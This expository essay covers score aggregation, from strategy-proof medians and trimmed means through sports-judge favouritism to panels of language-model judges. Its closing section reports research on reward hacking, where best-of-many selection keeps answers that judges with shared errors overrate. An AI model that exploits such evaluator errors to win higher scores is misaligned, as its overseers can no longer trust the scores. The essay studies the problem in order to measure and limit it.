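Suppose five colleagues want their office at 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25 degrees, and it is set to the median, 21. If the colleague who wants 23 asks for 30, the median stays at 21, and asking for less than 21 would make the office colder. The same reasoning works in reverse for those who want it cooler, and the colleague who wants 21 already has it. Each colleague therefore does at least as well by answering honestly as by giving any other answer, whatever the others ask for. Rules with this property are called strategy-proof. If the office used the average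 instead, the colleague who wants 23 could raise the temperature from 21.4 to 22.8 by asking for 30.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterised the strategy-proof rules that treat members alike and never choose a point when everyone would prefer another. Each rule takes the median of the n members' ideal points and n − 1 fixed points. These fixed points are usually called phantom voters, as in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021). For five members there are four phantoms. If two sit at each end of the scale, they cancel out and the rule gives the ordinary median. If all four sit at the bottom, the rule picks the lowest ideal point.

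Some limit on preferences is necessary, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only a dictatorship is strategy-proof when at least three outcomes can win and members may have any preferences. Suppose a committee spends the median of its members' requests on a project that costs 100. One member thinks partial funding is wasted, so that member wants to spend 100 but would rather spend 20 than 60. The others ask for 0, 20, 60 and 90. If the member honestly asks for 100, the median is 60. If the member asks for 0, the median is 20, which the member prefers.

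The guarantee also doesn't extend to panels that score several options and pick the one with the highest median, as majority judgment does. Suppose four evaluators give X 58, 62, 66 and 70, and give Y 55, 60, 63 and 75. The fifth honestly gives X 65 and Y 68. X then wins by a median of 65 to 63, although the fifth evaluator prefers Y. If that evaluator gives X 0 instead, X's median falls to 62 and Y wins. A score of 62 would have had the same effect, so the median does limit how far one evaluator can move X's score. But the evaluator still has a reason to exaggerate, because they care about which option wins, not about X's median.

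### Trimming when everybody exaggerates

Trimming seems like a compromise because it averages most of the scores but drops the extremes that a manipulator would send. In 2002 Hurley and Lior simulated trimmed means in panels where strategic votes occur with a given probability. Trimming works well if only one member exaggerates. Suppose five members have ideal points at 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, and only the last exaggerates, reporting 100. The mean rises from 39 to 42, but the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports, stays at 35.

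Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, study what happens when every member chooses their report with the rule in mind. Each member wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal point between 0 and 100. The rule drops the k lowest and k highest of the n reports, where n is odd, and averages the rest.

The usual definition of equilibrium, in which no single member can gain by changing their report, is almost no use here. If all five members report 70, the Olympic mean drops any single report that differs, so 70 is an equilibrium even if everyone wants 30. Louis and colleagues therefore look for strong equilibria, in which no group of members can all gain by changing their reports together.

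They prove that one always exists and that its result is unique. Unless the rule trims everything but the median, every member whose ideal is below the result reports 0, and every member whose ideal is above it reports 100. If a member's ideal is exactly the result, that member reports whatever keeps it there.

The result itself comes from Moulin's formula. If j members report 100 and the others report 0, the trimmed mean is

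100 × (j − k)/(n − 2k),

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. The values for j from 1 to n − 1 are the phantoms, and the equilibrium result is the median of the phantoms and the members' ideal points. For five members, the phantoms are 20, 40, 60 and 80 under the plain mean. Under the Olympic mean they are 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100.

With the ideal points above, the nine numbers under the plain mean are 5, 15, 20, 25, 40, 60, 65, 80 and 85, so the result is their median, 40. Three members report 0 and two report 100, and these reports average 40.

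| Rule | Result if all are honest | Equilibrium reports | Equilibrium result | Average distance from members' ideals | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 | 29 | 45 |
| Olympic mean | 35 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33.3 | 27.7 | 51.7 |
| Median | 25 | 0, 0, 25, 100, 100 | 25 | 26 | 60 |

Trimming doesn't discourage exaggeration here, because three members want a low result and the rule drops only one of their zeros. It also drops one of the two 100s, so the smaller side's share of the reports that count falls from two in five to one in three. Louis and colleagues prove that, in general, more trimming moves the result towards the median member's ideal point and away from the centre of the scale.

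Honest reporting does not produce this pattern. If five members' ideal results are 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100, honest reports give 33.2 under the mean, 22 under the Olympic mean and 30 under the median. The equilibrium results, in the same order, are 36, 33.3 and 30. Under the mean, the member who wants 36 gets it by reporting 80.

Whether a move towards the median is good depends on the panel's aim. In the table, more trimming brings the result closer to the members on average but further from the worst-off member. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), finds that, in general, trimming raises the average payoff and lowers the minimum.

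The researchers then tested the theory on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, 45 for each rule. In each of up to 80 rounds, the software put the students into new groups of five and gave each a different ideal point between 1 and 100. A student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's result and that ideal. Everyone could see all the ideal points, watch the others' reports change and revise their own until time ran out. The researchers chose the ideal points so that the rules' predicted results would differ.

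| Average distance | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the equilibrium prediction | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Result from what honest reports would give | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Result from the median ideal | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Result from the centre of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |
| Report from own ideal, all members | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| Report from own ideal, median member | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
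| Report from own ideal, the two next to the median | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Report from own ideal, the two outermost | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

The results changed with trimming as the theory predicts. Under both means, most reports were at one end of the scale or the other. The results under the two means fit a mixture of 77% equilibrium prediction and 23% honest outcome, so some students exaggerated less than they would in equilibrium. The Olympic mean made the outermost members about two points more honest on average, but the overall difference between the two means was less than one point and could be due to chance.

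Under the median, the member whose report decided the result was almost completely honest, but the outermost members were not, probably because their reports rarely mattered and they had no reason to be careful. A panel that uses the median shouldn't treat the spread of its scores as a record of what members think.

Louis and colleagues conclude that a panel that wants a moderate result may do best without trimming. This applies to groups like the ones they studied, whose members want different things, know what the others want and face no penalty for exaggerating.

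### Judges on the halfpipe

Professional judges are in a different position, since they are supposed to apply shared criteria and others can check their scores. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied judges in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks down a long channel of snow. Before the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the plain average of five judges' scores out of 100. From that season on, six or occasionally seven judges scored each run, and the highest and lowest scores were dropped.

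The data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs in World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2012/13 and 2023/24. No two judges on a panel may come from the same country, so at most one judge shares the skier's nationality. Before the change, these judges gave men 0.43 points more than the other judges on the same panel did, and women 0.58 more. Afterwards, they gave men 0.10 points less and women 0.21 more.

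The share of top scores given by compatriots fell too. On a panel of five, an unbiased compatriot would give the highest score 20% of the time, but the actual share was about 28% for both men and women. On panels of six, the unbiased share is 16.7%, and the actual share was 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women. Only the women's figure is still significantly above the unbiased share.

The regressions compare judges' scores for the same run and allow for how harsh each judge was in each season. The table gives the estimated premium in points, with the standard error of the change in brackets.

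| Scores | Premium without trimming | Change | Premium with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | −0.240 (0.168) | 0.125 |
| Men | 0.343 | −0.236 (0.174) | 0.107 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | −0.530 (0.220) | 0.105 |
| Women | 0.384 | −0.213 (0.259) | 0.171 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | −0.009 (0.495) | 0.468 |

The premium fell by two-thirds overall and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the fall itself isn't statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.168, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half a point to a small rise. Of eleven overlapping samples, only men's finals show a fall that is significant at the 5% level. Women's finals show no fall.

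Krumer and colleagues consider whether the larger panel could explain the fall. They measure the premium against the average of the other judges, so if the sixth judge gave the same score as the compatriot, the premium would shrink by a fifth even if nobody changed their behaviour. An extra judge can't shrink it by more than that without scoring above the compatriot, and the estimated fall is much larger.

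Two other changes are harder to rule out. An automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores was introduced around the 2019/20 season, so it was in use for most of the trimmed seasons in the data. Krumer and colleagues note that the spread of scores within a run didn't shrink when it came in. The judges also changed: of the 55 in the data, 29 scored before the rule change and 38 after, so only 12 did both. Adjusting for each judge's harshness doesn't account for differences in how much they favour compatriots. Snowboard halfpipe has always trimmed its scores, so comparing the two sports over the same years would help show how much of the fall was due to the rule.

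Even if trimming did reduce the bias, the laboratory results can still hold, partly because a judge who favours a compatriot usually acts alone. Suppose five judges give a run 86, 87, 87, 88 and 89, and the sixth, a compatriot of the competitor, honestly thinks it is worth 88. The trimmed mean is then 87.5. If the sixth judge gives 95 instead, it rises to 87.75, and a score of 89 has the same effect. Under a plain average of the six, the 95 would raise the result from 87.5 to 88.67. Trimming removes most of what a lone judge can gain by exaggerating, but in the laboratory several members exaggerated in the same direction and the rule dropped only one of their scores.

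This can't be the whole explanation, because the freeski premium was less than half a point to begin with, compared with an ordinary spread of about two points between judges. As with the typical figure skating judge, trimming usually doesn't remove a bias of that size, so a judge who cared only about the result would have little reason to give it up.

Reputation is a more plausible motive. The official results mark the deleted scores, so everyone can see whose score was too high. A judge who wants to help a compatriot should still give the highest score, because that keeps another judge's high score in the average. But a judge who wants to look fair will avoid giving a score that gets deleted. The students in Cyprus had no reputation to protect. Krumer and colleagues mention this motive but don't test it separately from the others.

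### Judges who hide their disagreement

If judges dislike having their scores crossed out, they may also suppress honest disagreement. *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (Lee, 2008) found signs of this in the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003, where judges adjusted their scores to reach a target level of agreement with the rest of the panel. An earlier version, *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (Lee, 2004), explains that the sport later assesses judges by how closely their scores match their colleagues', so an outlying score is a risk even when it is right. The spread of scores depended on the system used to assess the judges.

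This kind of agreement can mislead a panel. Suppose five evaluators each think a proposal is worth 59, but the applicant's reputation makes everyone expect a score of 65. If each evaluator moves halfway towards the expected score, all five report 62. The average is three points too high, and adding more evaluators who do the same doesn't correct it. With a cut-off of 62, the proposal gets five approvals instead of none. The scores also agree perfectly, so a sixth evaluator who honestly reports 59 looks like the outlier.

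Trimming doesn't seem to have made the freeski judges copy each other. If it had, the standard deviation of scores within a run should have fallen. Among judges scoring alongside a compatriot of the skier, it went from 2.01 before the change to 2.07 after it in men's events, and from 2.07 to 2.09 in women's.

A rule that discards a whole ballot puts more pressure on dissenters, because they lose their say on every option. Franaszek and Lewandowski (2025), in *Consensus Seeking*, analyse a Borda count that excludes the juror whose scores lie furthest from the panel's average. In their examples, five jurors each give four candidates 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Each juror cares only about who wins, and most about their favourite's chances.

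Exclusion can make a juror honest. Suppose four jurors have given candidates A, B, C and D the following points:

- Two give 4, 3, 2, 1.
- One gives 4, 3, 1, 2.
- One gives 3, 4, 2, 1.

The fifth juror likes B best and A second. Under the ordinary Borda count, an honest ballot of 3, 4, 2, 1 leaves A ahead by 18 to 17, but pushing A to the bottom with 1, 4, 3, 2 makes B win by 17 to 16. The exclusion rule would ignore the exaggerated ballot because it is the furthest from the average, and A would win by 15 to 13. If the fifth juror votes honestly, the rule excludes another juror and A and B tie at 14, which is a better result for the fifth juror.

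The exclusion rule can also give a juror a reason to conform. Suppose two jurors give candidates A, B, C and D scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and two give them 3, 4, 2 and 1. The fifth likes A best and B least, so their honest ballot is 4, 1, 2, 3. The ordinary count elects A, and no juror can gain by changing their ballot. The exclusion rule discards the fifth ballot as the furthest from the average, which leaves A and B tied. If the fifth juror instead copies the first two, the rule excludes one of B's supporters and A wins, but the panel never learns that one of its members thought B the worst candidate. In another example, a juror whose favourite is C votes for A instead, so C loses its only supporter.

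The ordinary Borda count can do much worse with the same preferences. Starting from honest ballots in the example with C's supporter, Franaszek and Lewandowski follow five successive ballot changes, each of which benefits the juror who makes it. After the fifth, D is tied for first place, although all five jurors think D is the worst candidate. The worst outcome they report under exclusion is a three-way tie between A, B and C.

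Two jurors who cooperate can get round the exclusion rule. Suppose three jurors prefer A and two prefer B. One of B's supporters casts an extreme ballot, which pulls the panel's average away from A and gets that juror excluded. The other can then rank A last without being the furthest from the average, and B ties with A instead of losing. Excluding two jurors would prevent this, but it would also exclude more jurors who honestly disagree with the panel.

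Based on these examples, Franaszek and Lewandowski hypothesize that exclusion works best when jurors already agree closely, as experts in a music competition might, and can increase misreporting when they don't. The examples are a handful of constructed panels, so they can't show how often either effect occurs.

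## Measured results from panels of language models

Researchers can collect thousands of scores from panels of language models, many more than a handful of constructed examples would provide, and corrupt as many of those scores as they like. Each model on a panel reads the same text, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and scores it under the same instructions. A small program, the parser, then extracts the numbers from the models' written replies.

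Verga and colleagues introduced the Panel of LLM (large language model) Evaluators in 2024. It averages the scores of several small models from different developers, and it did better than a single large judge on six datasets.

### Corrupting a panel on purpose

Averaging works well against ordinary noise, but a language model can also fail outright. It may refuse to answer, return text that the parser can't read, or give nearly everything top marks. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, tested whether a robust rule copes with such failures better than the average does. They collected scores from 13 openly available models, with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks:

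- HelpSteer 2 contains answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness.
- UltraFeedback contains answers that the model GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3 contains pairs of answers, and the target is a single number for how strongly people preferred one to the other.

The researchers formed four panels of three models and compared the average of the judges' scores with their geometric median, also called the spatial median, which Zwicker applied to ballots. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. Each attribute is one coordinate.

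Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 on two attributes. Two honest judges give it (3, 3) and (2, 2), and a faulty one gives it (0, 5). The average is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 points from the truth. The median of each attribute taken separately is (2, 3), which is 0.71 away. The geometric median is (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 away, because it is computed from both attributes together and the two honest judges pull it in similar directions.

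The researchers then replaced a random share of the judges' scores, from 10% to 50%, with one of four kinds of corrupt score:

- *Zeros* on every attribute, which is what the parser records when it can't read a reply.
- *Inverted* scores, the mirror image of the correct ones, so that a 1 out of 4 becomes a 3.
- *Random extremes*, where each attribute independently gets the lowest or the highest score.
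- *Far-out* scores, from a distribution centred ten points above the correct score and so wide that it has no mean.

The table gives some of the results for HelpSteer 2. The error is the root mean squared error, in points on the 0 to 4 scale.

| Corruption | Error of the average | Error of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Random extremes, 30% of scores | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Far-out scores, 40% of scores | 4,951 | 9.2 |

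When the corrupted scores were random extremes, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the average's on the same three judges. That figure is from one panel at one corruption rate, but the geometric median also beat the average at the other rates tested. Acharya and colleagues also report that this panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, did better than the 675-billion-parameter Mistral-Large-3, whose error was 1.55 under the same corruption. The comparison favours the panel, because a single judge has no other judges' scores to offset its corrupted ones.

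When corrupted scores were zeros or inverted, the geometric median and the average stayed within about 0.3 points of each other at every corruption rate. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher.

The small difference with zeros matters because zeros are the one kind of corruption that copies a failure the researchers had counted in real panels. The difference is small partly because a panel of three can withstand only one failure. Suppose the honest judges are exactly right, the correct score is t, and each score has a chance r of being replaced by zero. Each zero moves the average by t/3, so the average has a mean squared error of t²(r + 2r²)/3. The median is exactly right until at least two of the three scores are zero, when it is wrong by t, so its mean squared error is t²(3r² − 2r³). The two errors are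 equal at r = 1/6. Above that rate, the median is wrong less often than the average but has the larger mean squared error.

Real parsing failures were much rarer than one in six. Averaged over the 13 judges, the parser failed on 0.6% of replies for HelpSteer 2, 3.4% for HelpSteer 3 and none for UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer 3, the smallest model, Gemma-4B, failed 33% of the time and accounted for about three-quarters of the failures. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of 3.4%, a panel of three has at least one failure in 10% of cases and two or more in only 0.3%. The median would handle nearly all of these cases well, but so would leaving out the failed score. The software can detect a reply it can't read, so it never has to record a zero. Acharya and colleagues left these failures out of their uncorrupted baseline.

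In a control, each replacement score was the correct score plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. All the rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, presumably because the judges' own scores were less accurate than the noisy ones. The average was slightly more accurate than the other rules, as expected in theory when errors are unbiased.

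### Whether the average's bias has a limit

Acharya and colleagues use the contamination model from robust statistics, in which judge i gives a corrupt score with probability αᵢ. If the average corrupt score from that judge is μᵢ and the correct score is y, then the average of N judges has a bias of

(1/N) × [α₁(μ₁ − y) + α₂(μ₂ − y) + … + αₙ(μₙ − y)].

This bias has no upper limit, however large the panel. The proof gives one judge a corrupt score NB/αᵢ above the truth, which produces a bias of exactly B, and B can be arbitrarily large. If B is large enough, the corrupt score falls outside any scale with a maximum score.

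On a scale from 0 to K, no μᵢ can be more than K away from y, so the bias can't exceed αK, where α is the average of the judges' corruption rates. At the 3.4% rate with K = 4, the limit is 0.14 points. Clipping every score to the scale, or rejecting any score outside it, enforces this limit.

The experiment's outlying scores break this limit by design. If the correct score is 2 out of 4, only about 6% of them fall on the scale. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale, so neither rule gave a usable result. At a corruption rate of 40%, at least two of the three scores are corrupt in 35% of cases, which leaves the geometric median without a majority of uncorrupted scores. Clipping the scores to the scale would have limited either rule's error to 4 points. The real models' scores for HelpSteer 2 ran from −1 to 4, so such extreme scores don't seem to have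 been a problem in practice.

The case for a robust rule therefore depends on the random extreme scores, which no parser can detect because they lie within the scale. Acharya and colleagues injected these scores artificially, and they say the most important next step is to test against naturally occurring failures.

### Three judges, or two

Some benchmarks already use the median. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as lawyers on tasks built from 461 Chinese and American court cases. The model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and writes a memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judge the interview and the memo against lists of points that legal experts wrote. The panel's score is the median of the three judges' scores. If a judge comes from the same developer as the model under test, the benchmark excludes it and averages the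 other two scores.

Suppose three judges each mark a point as 1 if the memo covers it and 0 if not. If the marks are 1, 1 and 0, the median gives full credit and the average gives 0.67. The median of these three marks is a majority vote, so when two judges agree, the third can't change the result, whether that judge is mistaken or is the only one to notice that the memo gets the law wrong.

The switch to an average matters too, because marks of 1 and 0 from two judges give half credit. If each judge independently credits a point with probability 0.4, the expected score is 0.4 for the average of two marks but 3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³, or 0.352, for the median of three. The actual difference must be smaller, because real judges agree more often than independent ones would, and it disappears if they always agree. Still, averaging tends to be more generous for scores below 0.5, where 24 of the 26 models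 fell for legal reasoning, and it is used only for models from the judges' own developers. Some neighbours on the leaderboard are very close, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which has 0.440 from two judges, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which has 0.435 from three.

### How much a coarse scale loses

Cole argued for three grades over two because two grades hide certain changes in the scores. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) also recommend a third grade, because the ranking of their judges changed completely without it. Six models judged whether other models had planned the right calls to software tools. The judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, and a program calculated a reference score by comparing the plan with a known correct one. A judge's alignment is 100% if its grades always match the reference, and falls in proportion to the average gap between them.

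| Judge | Share of 0.5 grades | Alignment, three grades | Alignment, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.03, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. This is because of how Verma and colleagues removed the middle grade. They changed each 0.5 to a 0 if the reference was below 0.5, and to a 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 counted as correct. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 gave the most 0.5s and gained the most. A judge that answered 0.5 to everything would have made no errors. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the remapping inflates these judges' scores, but they also take the reshuffling as confirmation that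 the middle grade carries information. The reshuffling can't confirm that, because the remapping uses the right answers, which a judge using a real two-grade scale wouldn't have.

A fairer test would fix the cut-off before looking at the reference. The published counts of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave each pair of grades allow this for agreement between the two judges. They agree on 70% of grades when there are three possible grades, 97% if a 0.5 counts as a pass, and 73% if it counts as a fail. Despite the 97% agreement, counting a 0.5 as a pass does little to separate good plans from bad ones, because both judges then pass nearly everything.

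Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, instead questioned the judges separately in each format. Three models scored the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. The formats included accept or reject, a scale from 1 to 5, and a scale from 0 to 100. Each model gave one score per answer, taken from its most probable reply.

Gondara and colleagues measure a scale by its effective number of levels, which is one divided by the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. A scale with ten equally used levels has ten effective levels.

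| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top-scored answer is also GPT-4's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7 to 2.0 | 77 to 78% | 48 to 51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 60 to 66% | 48 to 58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0 to 9.9 | 40 to 47% | 54 to 62% |

Each range covers the three judges. A random choice would match GPT-4's top choice 36% of the time. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 scores on the scale from 0 to 100, and 75% to nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. By a related measure, which gives less weight to the most common scores, this scale has 9 to 12 levels. By either measure, it has two to three times the resolution of the five-point scale, rather than the twenty times that 101 scores would suggest.

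When the judge could only accept or reject each answer, it tied two or more for first place in over three-quarters of prompts, so a program that had to pick one chose among them at random. Some popular measures of agreement hide this problem. Suppose the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and the judge accepts a and b. Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, is 0.82, although the program picks a only half the time. Kendall's τ_a, which counts each tie as no information, is 0.67. By τ_b, accept or reject was the best format for two of the three judges, but by τ_a it was the worst of the three formats in the table for all of them.

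These figures are for one judge at a time. Three judges who each accept or reject produce totals from 0 to 3, so a panel has fewer ties, though ties are more common when the judges make the same mistakes. A program can also read the probability a model assigns to each possible reply, instead of only the reply. Gondara and colleagues note that this would make even a yes-or-no judge's scores effectively continuous.

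They then tested whether the format matters when choosing training examples. Using one judge's scores, they took the top-scored answer to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They trained 66 small models on these selections and on various baselines, and had four other models compare the results on 300 new prompts. Selection by score generally beat random selection. At the 50% level, models trained on answers chosen with the five-point scale won about 5 to 11 more prompts in every hundred than models trained on random answers, depending on the evaluating judge.

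No format reliably beat another. Accept or reject came out below the five-point scale in all 12 comparisons and below the 100-point scale in 11 of them, but the differences were smaller than the three to five prompts in a hundred, roughly, that the experiment could reliably detect. Gondara and colleagues warn that the lack of a detectable difference isn't evidence that the formats are equivalent. When the researchers kept only the top-scored 10% of answers (400 examples), two formats' selections overlapped by only 2% on average. Many different selections may be good enough to improve on random data, which would make the training result insensitive to how well a format ranks the answers.

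Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered subjects such as toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries. The researchers measured agreement between the students' average and the models' average with a coefficient that equals 1 when the two agree exactly. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100.

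Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so their experiment tests the range of the numbers and not how finely the scale divides opinions. The longest scale scored only 0.013 below the shortest. That gap could easily be chance, because with 150 items a single coefficient of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. The scale from 0 to 5 came first on four of the six benchmarks, while the scale from 0 to 100 was best for judging whether sentences have similar meanings, and the scale from 0 to 10 was best for open-ended answers.

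The two studies are consistent if a judge needs several grades to express its opinion but gains little from having a hundred. This explanation matches the earlier calculation that five well-placed grades keep 92% of the information in normally distributed scores.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Robust rules and finer scales don't help when the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven developers did so. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset contributed 1,000 items, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

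Kohli recorded whether each judge was right or wrong on each item and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges' mistakes. The effective number of independent votes is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
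|---|---|---|---|
| Effective independent votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall from independent voting | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |

Kohli found 2.0 effective votes on a fourth task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The last row compares the panel with a simulation in which each judge makes its usual kinds of mistakes, but independently of the others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

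Some items are hard for everybody, which could lead even independent judges to make the same mistakes. To account for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's mistakes within the groups. The average correlation between judges' mistakes fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the overlap. Some items may still be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't reveal, but the panel's judges would still share the resulting mistakes.

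The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify that judge only by checking the answers. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a user wouldn't have known which to choose. On MNLI the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel beat that by 4.5 points. This gain over the average reconciles Kohli's findings with those of Verga and colleagues, who, according to Kohli, compared their panels with the average judge.

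Adding judges beyond the first five helped very little. On MNLI, five judges provided on average 1.96 of the full panel's 2.18 effective votes. At that level of correlation, no panel of such models, however large, could exceed about 2.6 effective votes. Acharya and colleagues measured errors instead and found a similar limit, with their panels' errors levelling off at three judges.

Instructions given to every judge can cause some of the error a panel shares, and rewording them is much easier than finding judges that make different mistakes. AgentJudgeBench told every judge to give full marks unless it saw a clear fault. Verma and colleagues changed the default grade from 1 to 0.5 for the hardest tasks, where the judges had no correct plan to compare with. The judges' average alignment rose by 5.6 points on plans from the weakest model and by 4.1 on those from the second weakest, but by at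 most 1 point on plans from the three strongest. The original wording had made all six judges too generous to bad plans.

Learning weights from labelled data doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Kohli also cites a method by Zhao and colleagues that models the correlations between judges and reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Modelling all the correlations for nine judges means estimating 36 correlations and nine variances, which takes more labelled cases than weighting by accuracy.

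### Choosing the best of many answers

Shared error does more harm when the panel's scores decide which of many answers to keep. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a program that generates K answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner is often one the panel has overrated, because overrating raises an answer's average.

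If the error in the panel's average follows a bell curve with variance v, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner among K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant error in the panel's scores for that question. About one answer in K would be overrated by more than this amount, since the chance of an answer being overrated by more than x is roughly e to the power −x²/(2v), ignoring factors that change more slowly with x. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice the bound. The bound holds for any errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, even if the errors for different answers are related.

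The variance v includes the effect of the judges' shared error. The following figures assume that all K answers are equally good, so the panel picks the one it overrates most. They are in units of the standard deviation of one judge's error.

| Answers generated | Nine independent judges | Nine judges, correlation 0.3 | Unlimited judges, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
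| 100 | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.99 | 1.78 |

Going from ten answers to a thousand roughly doubles the overrating in every column. With a thousand answers, even an unlimited panel of correlated judges overrates the winner more than a panel of nine independent judges does. Using a median wouldn't remove the error the judges share.

The judges' disagreement does not reveal this. Suppose each answer's true quality were higher by some amount h, which differs from answer to answer, and every judge's error were lower by the same h. The scores would not change, so neither would the differences between judges. Afrin and Shihab conclude that no analysis of the scores alone can measure the shared error, so a panel needs an outside reference for the quality of the answers.

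An error in the reference looks like an error that all the judges share. If the reference is too high by some amount, every judge appears to be too low by that amount. Afrin and Shihab show that a reference whose independent error has variance τ² adds exactly τ² to every judge's measured error variance and to the measured covariance between every pair of judges. For example, if each judge's error has a variance of 1, the true correlation is 0.2 and τ² is 0.25, the measured correlation is 0.45/1.25, or 0.36. Nine judges then appear to be worth 2.3 votes when they are really worth 3.5.

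Kohli's figures could contain some of this effect, because the majority of 100 people may not be the best standard for the right answer on a contested item. The derivation assumes numerical scores, not right-or-wrong labels, so it can't be used to estimate how much. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references and measuring how the judges' errors relative to one reference vary with their errors relative to the other. The references' errors then cancel out, provided they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Two similar language models would not meet that condition as references, but a held-out judge and an automatic check of the answer might.
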